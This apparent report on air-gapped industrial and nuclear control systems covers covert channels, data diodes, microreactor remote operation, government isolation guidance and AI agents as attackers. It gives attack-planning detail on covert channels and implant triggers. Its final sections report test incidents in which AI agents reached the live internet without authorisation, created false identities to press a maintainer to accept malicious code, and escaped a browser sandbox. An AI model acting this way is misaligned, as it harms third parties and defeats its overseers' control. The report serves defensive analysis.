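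| aIR-Jumper | Infrared light | Both | About 160 m out (calculated); inward range not measured | 20–40 bits per second out, 120 in | An implant with access to security cameras; a view of a camera or of the area it films |
| RAMBO | Radio from memory | Out | 7 m or 3 m | 100 or 1,000 bits per second | An implant; a radio receiver nearby |
| SmartAttack | Ultrasound | Out | From the computer to the user's wrist | About 20 bits per second | An implant; a speaker; an infected smartwatch |
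| Staat and colleagues | Radio into a circuit board | In | 20 m | 1,000 bits per second, 6.2% wrong | An implant that controls the converter; knowledge of the board; a strong transmitter |

### Sending a program or a trigger

A small malicious program might take up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. The time needed to send it varies enormously between channels.

| Rate | One byte | 100 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
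| 8 bits per hour | 1 hour | 11.4 years |
| 100 bits per second | 0.08 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.008 seconds | 13 minutes 20 seconds |

Heat is therefore useless for delivering software. At 100 bits per second an attacker would have to stay near the plant for over two hours, which is awkward but possible. The radio channel into circuit boards is faster still, though its errors add to the time. With 6.2% of bits wrong, a program of this size would arrive with nearly 50,000 errors and almost certainly wouldn't run. The sender has to add repair data, as some diode software does. If a fraction p of the bits is wrong at random, the largest share of the transmission that can carry useful data is

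C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.062 this is about 0.66, so the program would take at least 20 minutes. Staat and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the cable they used to collect readings, so a real attack might have fewer.

Even the slowest channel can trigger an implant that is already in place. At eight bits an hour, one byte takes an hour to arrive and can select any of 256 actions stored in the implant. Stuxnet had to rely on the speed of the motors to determine when to begin. With a trigger sent from outside, an attacker could choose the moment, such as a day when part of the safety system is out of service for maintenance.

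A one-byte trigger would probably be too short for the heat channel, because ordinary warming and cooling could produce the same pattern. If the implant read these temperature changes as random bits at eight an hour, any particular byte would turn up about every 32 hours. A 32-bit trigger would take four hours to send but would appear by chance only about once in 61,000 years.

At eight bits an hour, heat can carry 168 bytes a week, so a USB drive plugged in once a week would deliver anything larger sooner. An attacker could use both, installing the software from a drive and later triggering it with heat.

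### Real attacks and the case against the experiments

There is little sign that anyone has used these channels in a real attack. All 17 spying frameworks that ESET compared crossed air gaps on USB drives. In *RAMBO*, Guri counts more than 25 pieces of malware that targeted isolated or highly secured networks, but gives no example that signalled by heat, light, sound or radio. *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) mentions a 2013 claim that malware called BadBIOS passed messages between isolated laptops by ultrasound, but does not confirm it. Real cases could have gone unnoticed, since a burst of radio leaves no trace.

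An attacker who has already put an implant into a safety controller has done the hard part and may have little use for these signals, because the implant can be programmed to act by itself. The researchers also acknowledge serious limits. *BeatCoin* (2018), on stealing cryptocurrency keys, calls BitWhisper "less relevant" for that purpose because it is so slow. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes a sound link that carried 20 bits per second between laptops 19 metres apart, but notes that computers in secure places less often have both speakers and microphones.

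*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes one of the newest channels, which has similar weaknesses. It leaks data by switching USB devices on and off. The implant needed administrator rights and sent at most one bit per second. In two versions, the switching made a phone stop and start charging or changed a mouse's light, which the user might notice. A third used radio signals, but the antenna had to touch the USB cable to pick them up.

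The researchers answer that a slow channel is enough to send a small secret. At 0.2 bits per second, the slowest rate in *SPECTER*, a 256-bit key would take about 21 minutes. Staat and colleagues add that an attacker may want to update an implant, give it a new target, time its action or remove it before anyone finds it. The route used to install the implant may no longer be available, especially if it needed a person on site or a tampered delivery.

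This reply is convincing for espionage, where one stolen key can open many documents, but weaker for sabotage. Most saboteurs would have easier ways in, such as a contractor's laptop, and an implant can use the date or the plant's own readings as its trigger. A covert channel would help mainly when the attacker has to time the attack from outside and the plant has closed the ordinary routes.

### Shielding, distance and removed parts

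The heat channel is the easiest to block, because moving the two computers more than 40 centimetres apart is enough. For radio, organisations can ban receivers within several metres of isolated computers, but this takes space and does little about a powerful transmitter outside the fence.

Metal shielding blocks incoming signals as well as outgoing ones. When Staat and colleagues put their board in a metal enclosure, the radio signal disappeared from its readings. Many industrial controllers stand in metal cabinets, which may give them some of the protection that the bare boards in the main experiments lacked. Standard tests for shielded equipment measure only the signals it emits, so a device that passes may still be able to receive them. Circuit design also helped, as a continuous layer of grounded copper under a board reduced the number of sensitive inputs from 87 to 53.

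Guri found that copper foil blocked the radio waves from computer memory, but he considers shielding too expensive for wide use. Shielding also doesn't stop every kind of signal. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* lists a method that uses magnetic fields to get data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

As with USB ports, removing parts is more reliable than switching them off in software. A computer can't play ultrasonic tones through a speaker that has been removed. An infrared-blocking filter on a security camera stops incoming infrared commands, but also prevents the camera from seeing in the dark.

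A plant can't remove the analogue-to-digital converters from its control equipment, because the equipment needs them to read pressures and temperatures. The main defence against commands sent by radio is therefore shielding, which has to account for the cables. One of the inputs that Staat and colleagues tested picked up the signal only while a USB cable was attached, because the cable acted as the antenna. A cable that runs into a metal cabinet could do the same, so the plant should test the cabinet with its cables connected.

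## What isolation costs: remote-run reactors and plants told to prepare to disconnect

A barrier that keeps an attacker's commands out of a plant also blocks commands from the plant's own staff when they are off site. Large plants can accept this because they have people on site day and night. Two developments have made this drawback harder to ignore. Developers of very small reactors hope to run them with few or no staff on site, so they want to control them remotely. Governments have also asked operators of power grids, waterworks and other infrastructure to prepare to disconnect their control networks from everything else for months.

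### Staffing a 20-megawatt reactor

A microreactor generates at most 20 megawatts of electricity, about a sixtieth of a large modern reactor's output, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when that summary appeared in 2026. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) argues that the older American licensing rules suit microreactors poorly because they assume a large plant at a fixed site with many staff.

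The number of staff does not shrink in proportion to the reactor. Filling one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five full-time people. Suppose those five cost $1 million a year and the reactor produces 90% of its maximum output (both assumed figures). It then generates 20 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 157,680 megawatt-hours a year. If one post covers n reactors, it adds

c = 1,000,000 / (157,680 × n) ≈ 6.34/n dollars per megawatt-hour

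With someone at every microreactor, the post costs $6.34. At a reactor 60 times as large, the same post would cost about 11 cents. If one operator in a distant control room looked after ten microreactors, the cost would fall to 63 cents. A real plant has several such posts, including guards, so the gap is wider.

In April 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a set of licensing rules for microreactors. The NRC says applicants could include designs and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation, and the trade magazine POWER reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC also asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, with answers due by June 15. The NRC expects Part 57 to save the agency and the industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion.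 Most of this would come from fewer exemption requests and simpler reviews, so the estimate does not show what remote operation is worth.

### Watching, commanding and leaving the reactor alone

An operator who only monitors a reactor remotely needs no inbound link. The readings leave through an outward data diode, and if one looks wrong, the operator calls someone near the site. But the diode also blocks remote commands to lower the power or restart the reactor after a shutdown.

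| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | Is an outward diode enough? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on site | Readings go out | Yes | Wages for posts filled day and night |
| Remote monitoring with a crew nearby | Readings go out | Yes | Delay while the crew travels |
| Autonomous operation | Readings go out; staff occasionally carry in new software | Yes | Proving beforehand that the program can cope alone |
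| Remote control | Readings go out and commands come in | No | A permanent path that an attacker could use |

A plant that runs autonomously can keep its data diode, but it depends more heavily on its software, which may already be faulty or malicious when it is installed. Nobody is on site to notice a mistake, and someone has to travel there to correct one.

The NRC's draft guide DG-5103 accepts that some plants may need remote monitoring, access or control. The plant would have to specify the conditions and equipment that make this possible, and ensure that remote access gives an attacker no wired or wireless route for any stage of a cyberattack that leads to a serious accident or an intrusion.

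"Any stage" makes this condition demanding, because a command link could violate it without reaching the safety system, if an attacker could use the link as a first step towards that system. A developer can apparently comply either by designing a reactor that stays safe whatever commands it receives or by keeping the link away from every system that matters. The draft also requires remote and autonomous operation to pass the guide's analyses of functions and of individual systems.

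An outward data diode can feed a remote security centre that only receives data, but a centre that responds to attacks automatically would need an inbound link to the plant. The draft allows automatic responses, but mentions that the plant may need to check whether the centre itself opens an attack path.

### Sandia's boundaries for a sodium-cooled reactor

*Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (Maccarone, Brulles and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a Sandia National Laboratories template with four security levels.

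| Level | Main contents | Permitted network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety equipment | Out to Levels 3 and 2 through a data diode |
| 3 | Control-room screens and the main control system | Out to Level 2; only handshakes and acknowledgements come back |
| 2 | Approved documents, work orders and the engineers' historian | Both ways to Level 1 through a firewall |
| 1 | Business and engineering computers | The internet, through a firewall |

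The control room is outside the diode. Its operators can see readings from the safety equipment but can't send anything back over the network. Inside Level 4, the protection system uses analogue signals to operate the reserve shutdown system.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 2 is weaker. It lets acknowledgements return, so ordinary TCP software works without a gateway. But it relies on software to distinguish acknowledgements from commands, so it has the same weakness as a firewall. A second diode would remove that weakness but would require gateway software.

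A control room in another city couldn't send commands through the business network, because the template allows only acknowledgements from Level 2. A developer would need a dedicated line that extended Level 3 beyond the site's fence. Under DG-5103, the network zones around the most critical systems should not extend past their physical boundary, so a distant control room seems compatible with the draft only if its equipment isn't among those systems.

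Maccarone and colleagues argue for building security into the design partly on grounds of cost. Owners of existing plants had to add protection to finished systems, and they often ended up with one large isolated area, where controlling access and tracking portable media takes extra effort. Developers of new reactors can plan the boundaries while they can still move equipment, which might be cheaper. Maccarone and colleagues give no figure for the saving.

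### For and against a command link

The best argument for allowing remote commands comes from the first step of the method behind the Sandia template. Designers assume that the attacker already controls every digital system and can order anything the equipment is physically able to do, so a remote command link would give the attacker no additional power. If the reactor still can't release dangerous amounts of radiation, it needs no further protection against that scenario. Maccarone and colleagues point out that this result holds even if the official description of the attacker later changes, because the analysis already assumes full control.

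A sceptic can accept this reasoning and still object to the link. The conclusion depends on the physical analysis being correct, and it applies to the reactor as designed. DG-5103 calls it vital that a plant relying on such a conclusion keep evaluating changes to the facility, since a modification could invalidate the conclusion. An intruder who took over a control centre with command over ten reactors would also gain command of all ten at once. Part 57 would allow approval of fleets of identical reactors, so a flaw in one would probably exist in the rest.

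The analysis also considers radiation and intruders, but not the loss of electricity to customers. A microreactor may be the only large source of power for a mine or a military base, so an attacker could do serious harm by switching it off, without damaging the fuel. If the reactor's physics limits accidents as well as developers hope, the argument for a command link is fairly strong at sites with another source of power and weak at sites without one.

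A developer could reduce the risk by limiting the inbound link to one function, shutting the reactor down. The receiver at the reactor would connect to the rest of the plant only through a relay that opens to trigger the shutdown. An attacker who took over the control centre, the line and the receiver could stop the reactor but couldn't raise its power or load a program. Such a link might satisfy the draft guide, because the NRC generally doesn't count a forced safe shutdown as an adverse impact. Somebody would still have to travel to the site to restart the reactor. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, a 20-megawatt reactor would lose 20 × 24 × $100 = $48,000 for each day of lost output.

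### Three months alone

A reactor that depends on commands from another city would do badly under the advice that governments now give to infrastructure operators. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published the original version of this advice, CI Fortify, in October 2025 ("CI" stands for critical infrastructure). It asks operators to be able to do two things:

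- isolate their vital control systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services;
- rebuild those systems completely and quickly if an attacker damages them.

CISA launched an American version on May 5, 2026. Its target, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". Operators should assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to the control network. The two agencies, along with the FBI and agencies from other countries, issued joint technical guidance on July 28.

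In iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian agency explained the choice of three months. She said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so the target makes companies plan properly. She also said it would give them a basis for continuing if a crisis lasted longer. The figure seems to be more a planning target than a forecast of how long an attack would last.

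The joint guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), tells operators to identify their most important customers and decide how much power or water those customers need. They then record every connection to the systems that supply it. Full isolation is the last resort. In an example, a fictitious electricity company disconnects in five stages:

1. It stops staff who work remotely from reaching the control network.
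2. It stops remote access from computers on its own premises.
3. It cuts every link between the control network and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control networks.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

Under the guidance, a physically separate control network may not share even a switch or a server with another network, and nobody should be able to control its backup generators from a less critical network. Dividing shared equipment by software settings is only a temporary measure. Companies spread over large areas may have to send control traffic over a telephone company's lines, in which case they should treat the carrier as potentially hostile and encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices. CISA (2026) still describes physical isolation as the most risk-effective solution.

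None of this is binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) predicts that it will count in lawsuits and insurance disputes after an incident. The law firm advises on such disputes, so it has a reason to think so. CISA has begun a pilot programme to assess operators' ability to run in isolation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency's regional offices, which have a key part in that work, have lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations.

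### What would stop working

Operators have apparently said little in public about what they would lose, so most descriptions come from agencies, lawyers and suppliers. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists supplier support, remote monitoring, cloud tools and services on the business network. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense, writing in POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, adds supplier-managed protective relays and data historians that send live data to other companies. He says most utilities are less isolated than they assume, which agrees with what American government assessors reported in 2011.

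Rockwell Automation, which sells control equipment and security services, says it remotely monitors, administers, patches and maintains systems for a water utility at all hours, and that this has reduced the burden on the utility's workforce. During three months of isolation, the utility's own staff would have to do this work, and they may no longer have the numbers or the skills for it.

Less visible services may fail too. The joint guidance lists several that control networks often share with the office, including the systems that check passwords, issue digital certificates and set clocks. If a certificate expires during isolation and nobody inside can renew it, two working machines may stop communicating. Recovery software may also need to contact a licensing server before running.

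Clocks fail more gradually. A computer clock that drifts by 20 parts per million, a plausible figure for ordinary hardware, would be wrong after 90 days by

20 × 10⁻⁶ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 156 seconds

A furnace controller wouldn't be affected, but engineers couldn't use the records to work out which of two substations failed first, because such failures can happen within a second of each other. The remedy is a time source inside the control network.

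Two cases suggest how preparing to disconnect might help. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution after an intrusion into its office computers, and the east coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian agency cites this as an example of how far control systems depend on office systems. A tested way to run the pipeline without office systems might have kept some fuel moving. In Ukraine, engineers isolated substations by hand during Russian attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016, iTnews reports, but they were improvising.

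Operators have to disconnect their systems to find out what would fail. The agencies recommend testing all the vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal that it depends on another.

### The bill

The hardware can be the smallest expense. Story and den Besten's home-built diode needed about $70 of parts, while commercial products can cost more than $100,000. The commercial price also covers gateway software and technical support, whereas a plant that builds its own diode has to pay its engineers to test and maintain it.

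The table estimates some of the other costs. Apart from the $100,000, the inputs are assumptions, chosen to show which quantities matter.

| Cost | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' travel when no data can leave | $3,000 a visit | A $100,000 gateway pays for itself once it has replaced 34 visits |
| Errors in copying figures by hand | 200 figures a day for 90 days, one in 1,000 wrong | 18 wrong figures |
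| The same, with a second person checking | The checker catches nine errors in ten | About two wrong figures |
| Daily visits to sites that staff can no longer monitor remotely | 50 sites, one hour each, for 90 days | 4,500 hours of work |

The first row compares a diode with an air gap. On these assumptions, the diode is cheaper for a plant that often needs outside advice. The cost in the last row is harder to avoid. A company with many small sites could restore the readings by installing a diode at each one, but staff would still have to travel to operate a valve.

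Rebuilding the network may cost more than any of these. A company whose control and office systems share switches, storage and servers has to buy and run a second set. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would need to invest and perhaps change their systems' architecture, though she gave no amount. She said the agency had published the advice now so companies could include the work in multi-year investment plans.

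There seems to be no reliable public count of how many plants use data diodes. American nuclear power is the clearest case of wide adoption, since nearly all operating plants have security plans based on the industry template that calls for one-way devices. Those plants have large staffs to do the manual work and a regulator that enforces their plans, so their example doesn't show that a small water utility could do the same.

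### Does a diode reduce compliance work?

Diode vendors say their products reduce compliance work. This is partly true under NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American electricity grid. Many of the requirements apply to equipment of medium importance only if it has "External Routable Connectivity", which the standards define as a two-way connection. A substation that sends data out through a diode and has no other outside connection avoids those requirements.

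A diode spares the owner some requirements, but not the patching requirement, which covers all equipment of high and medium importance. The owner still has to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and then either install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. A diode can even slow this work, because staff have to bring the patches in by another route.

The savings for nuclear plants are also limited. Maccarone and colleagues say the older approach places a large burden on plants by requiring them to apply a long set of controls to every critical device. A new reactor whose design rules out the serious consequences could need far fewer controls. But under DG-5103, even a manufacturer that loads fuel at its factory and needs no digital equipment for the required protection would still need a security programme, which includes training staff, assessing modifications and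 keeping records.

### When isolation makes a plant less safe

The joint guidance warns that during isolation, systems miss patches, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and infected removable media become a greater danger. These risks can reinforce one another, because staff carry more USB drives when the network links are gone, while the station that scans the drives may no longer receive updates.

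A missing security patch matters less while the network is isolated, because fewer attackers can reach the flaw. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, on Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* page, Patrick Miller argues that when control systems can't install patches within three days, exposure to the internet is the one timeline their owners control. The danger returns when the plant reconnects, since attackers have had months to study its unfixed flaws. The plant should install the missing patches before it reconnects.

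This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary faults. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its safety controller fails to shut the process down once in every 100 times. No attacker is involved, so isolation offers no protection. If the process needs an emergency shutdown twice a year and isolation delays the correction by three months, the expected number of failed shutdowns in that time is

2 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005

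or about one chance in 200. Isolation would have to prevent attacks of at least similar likelihood and severity to justify that delay. In practice, a plant should carry in such a correction by hand after testing it, and accept the small risk that the update is malicious.

Losing outside experts can also be dangerous. A specialist who monitors the vibration of many turbines may recognise a failing bearing before the plant's own staff do. An air gap cuts that specialist off from the readings, while an outward diode still lets them through. The agencies accept that diodes may keep some data flowing during a long isolation. They advise operators to consult experts first, because a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping the handshakes that software expects. In CISA's scenario, a diode would not help if the telephone and internet connections beyond it had failed.

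### Adding a way back in

Plants that find isolation too burdensome can add an inbound link. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) notes that many operators and their contractors accept some risk to get remote access, and urges them to reconsider. Where remote access is essential, it recommends a private network connection instead of the public internet. This hides the plant from people who scan the internet for targets. But neither a private connection nor encryption protects the plant if an attacker has taken over a supplier's computer, because that computer is at the other end of the connection.

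A plant can also keep the inbound link physically disconnected until somebody on site turns a switch. If a supplier needs access for two hours a month, the link is open for 24 hours a year, or 0.27% of the time. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's computer can wait for those hours, just as he can wait for somebody to turn a safety controller's key. But he can't choose when the link opens, and the plant can have an engineer watch everything the supplier does.

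The plant should also be able to operate without the inbound link. In the agencies' five-stage example, the company gives up remote access first, long before it isolates itself completely. Staff on site can then take over, but a reactor with nobody on site also has no one to turn the switch, so its owner must leave the link connected or wait for a crew to arrive.

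## Attackers of greater ability, including AI agents

A data diode's hardware cannot carry a message back across the link it protects, so greater skill gives an attacker no advantage there. Skill may still help on the attack paths that stay open, such as deceiving staff or corrupting a supplier. This matters in practice because, in tests in 2026, AI agents (AI models that work through a task by running commands and reading the results) completed simulated attacks on industrial networks, and some acted against real people and organisations that nobody had told them to target.

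### Why skill is worth nothing on a one-way link

To get through a firewall, an attacker has to find a message that its software handles wrongly. Such messages may be extremely rare, and much of a hacker's skill lies in finding them faster than by guessing. No message can get through an outward diode to the plant, so being better at searching doesn't help.

Story and den Besten likewise argue that software defences only make an attack harder, whereas the physical properties of a diode guarantee that data flows in only one direction.

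The guarantee also holds against repetition, which matters with AI because an agent can try again cheaply. If each attempt over a two-way link succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, 300 attempts succeed about 95% of the time. With p = 0, the result is zero for any n.

This reasoning applies to a real diode, a real air gap and a write-protect switch that breaks a circuit, but not to a key like the Tricon's, which software reads. It also assumes that somebody has identified every way into the hardware. Staat and colleagues got data by radio into circuit boards that had no radio, so an attacker who understands the physics better than the designers did might find an input they overlooked. Nobody seems to have found a comparable way back through a diode's fibre. Even so, a finding that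 a diode has no receiver applies only to the equipment examined, and is only as reliable as the examination.

### Where a skilled attacker would turn

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that capable attackers will not attack the diode itself. They can persuade a technician to plug in a drive, or corrupt a program at the supplier before the plant receives it. They can send in software that needs no further orders, as Stuxnet's makers did, or that waits for a slow trigger. They can also tamper with the plant's data after it has left the plant, so that people act on false information.

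Operators can catch a false reading on an outside copy by checking their own screens, but that safeguard is weak if a specialist company does the analysis for the plant. An attacker who controls that company's computers could make a failing turbine bearing look sound, and the specialist would advise the plant not to replace it. The attacker would need skill to keep the false readings plausible for months. Someone inside the plant could read a few values to the specialist by telephone each week, and the specialist could catch the fraud by comparing them with the copy.

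Self-contained software may also become easier to write. Stuxnet's makers had to learn about the plant in advance, but an implant that contained an AI model might be able to examine the plant's programs after it arrived and work out what to do. This is speculation, since none of the tests described below covered it, and the strongest models need far more computing power than an engineering workstation has. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that two models that anyone can download matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

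### Three attack paths and two attackers

A small calculation shows how both sides can be right. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose an attacker tries three paths, with chance n of succeeding by the network, m by removable media and s through a supplier. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − n)(1 − m)(1 − s)

An outward diode with no bypass sets n to zero and leaves m and s alone.

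| | Ordinary attacker | Abler attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Network (n) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Removable media (m) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supplier (s) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| At least one works, no diode | 57% | 93% |
| At least one works, with a diode | 14.5% | 28% |

For the ordinary attacker, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.5725 without a diode and 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145 with one.

The diode removes the network path completely, so a more capable attacker gains no advantage there. Such an attacker has a 28% chance of success against a system with a diode, compared with 57% for an ordinary attacker against a system without one. But 28% is nearly double the ordinary attacker's 14.5% chance when a diode is in place, and the diode does not limit how high this remaining risk can rise.

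The diode reduces the attacker's total chance of success by n(1 − m)(1 − s), which is 43 percentage points for the ordinary attacker and 65 for the abler one. The reduction grows with ability as long as most of the improvement is in network attacks, but it shrinks once the other paths are nearly certain to succeed. If n, m and s are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the diode lowers the total chance of success only from 100% to 94%.

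The attack paths are unlikely to be independent. A plant that neglects its cables probably neglects its USB drives too. Information stolen by one path, such as a list of the plant's controllers, can help an attacker on another. Different paths may also end at the same obstacle, such as a controller's key switch, which could block them all if set to the right position.

The diode still provides much of its benefit despite this problem. Regardless of how the three chances depend on one another, the chance that at least one path works cannot be lower than the largest of them or higher than their sum. With the diode, that chance is between 10% and 15% for the ordinary attacker and between 20% and 30% for the more capable one. The diode therefore lowers it by at least 35 percentage points for the ordinary attacker (0.5 − 0.15) and at least 60 for the more capable one (0.9 − 0.3).

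A more serious weakness is that the table holds m and s fixed. An attacker who finds the network closed will put the effort into drives and suppliers instead, which raises both m and s. The abler attacker's chance with removable media would have to rise from 20% to 92% to cancel the diode's benefit entirely. The few attackers who have a willing courier inside the plant might manage that.

### AI agents on simulated networks

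AISI measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

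AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it never finished Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the sections that represent ordinary office computing, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, which no model had completed by then.

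That changed in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely; three successes, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The ranges are easier to attack than a real plant. The agent starts with network access, faces no defenders, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell from the April results whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

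These results also depend on two-way traffic. An agent sends a command, reads the response and chooses the next command, which it could not do across an outward diode. The results are therefore evidence only about the network path. They are a reason to raise n in the calculation, perhaps from 0.5 towards 0.9, but with the diode in place n is zero in either case.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that rate, tasks would become about 14 times as long in 18 months, and a plant might have to wait that long between outages to correct a controller's software. AISI doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, but even if the growth were much slower, it would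 be hard to update control equipment fast enough, whereas a diode keeps blocking inbound messages without updates.

Newer models have gone further against ordinary software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra escaped the browser sandbox that confines web pages. The model also turned an ordinary user's rights into full control of an operating system hardened against attack. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its own scale for dangerous hacking ability. The security company Irregular tested the model with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

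Astra defeated only software barriers. An attacker with such a model may find it easier to break into a gateway's software, but not to get past a data diode's one-way fibre link.

Results on industrial equipment are scarcer. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that reached the top ten in a 48-hour industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. The competition involved work such as analysing malware and network traffic, which is as useful to a plant's defenders as to its attackers. AISI's listed posts up to October 26, 2026 include no newer result on an industrial range, and Astra seems to have no public Cooling Tower score. The newest models can probably do more than the May figures show.

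AI can also increase the number of capable attackers, as the research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Its researchers watched one AI model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A plant that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could therefore make the next one cheaper. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders, and AISI says it is now developing such tests.

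### Persuading the people who carry things in

Someone has to plug in removable media or a bypass cable, so a plant also has to consider how well AI can persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, was published in June 2026 and later extended.

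In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

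AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on the 100-point scale. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group.

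The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the coached debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than they did. Accuracy mattered little, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

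None of this measures whether a technician at a nuclear plant would break a rule. A donation of a few pence costs the giver almost nothing, and the participants had agreed to talk with strangers. People may be harder to persuade when their job is at stake, or easier when the request seems to come from a colleague they trust.

The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again in September 2026, up to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Such fading would matter a good deal to a political campaign but hardly at all to a saboteur, who only needs to persuade one person to plug in a drive once.

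A plant can remove the advantage the AI gained in the text experiments from sending long messages instantly, by letting staff act on an unusual request only after a telephone call to a known number. The AI might still be as persuasive as an expert human, and the experiments didn't test speech. A rule that a second person must approve every drive helps more if that person hasn't heard the same story. If an attacker has a 20% chance of persuading each of two people independently, it persuades both 4% of the time. If the first person passes the argument on to the second, the chance could be close to 20%.

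### AI agents that reached the internet during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), the models were taking a test of hacking ability in an isolated research environment, where OpenAI had deliberately reduced some of the safeguards. They gained access to the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the test.

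An environment from which a program can reach the internet is not physically isolated. The test computers must have had some two-way connection to the outside, which software or its settings were supposed to restrict. The case therefore resembles the networks that owners wrongly believed to be separate, and it doesn't show that an AI agent crossed an air gap.

AISI also had an incident, between July 25 and 28, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes in more detail. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence.

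In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

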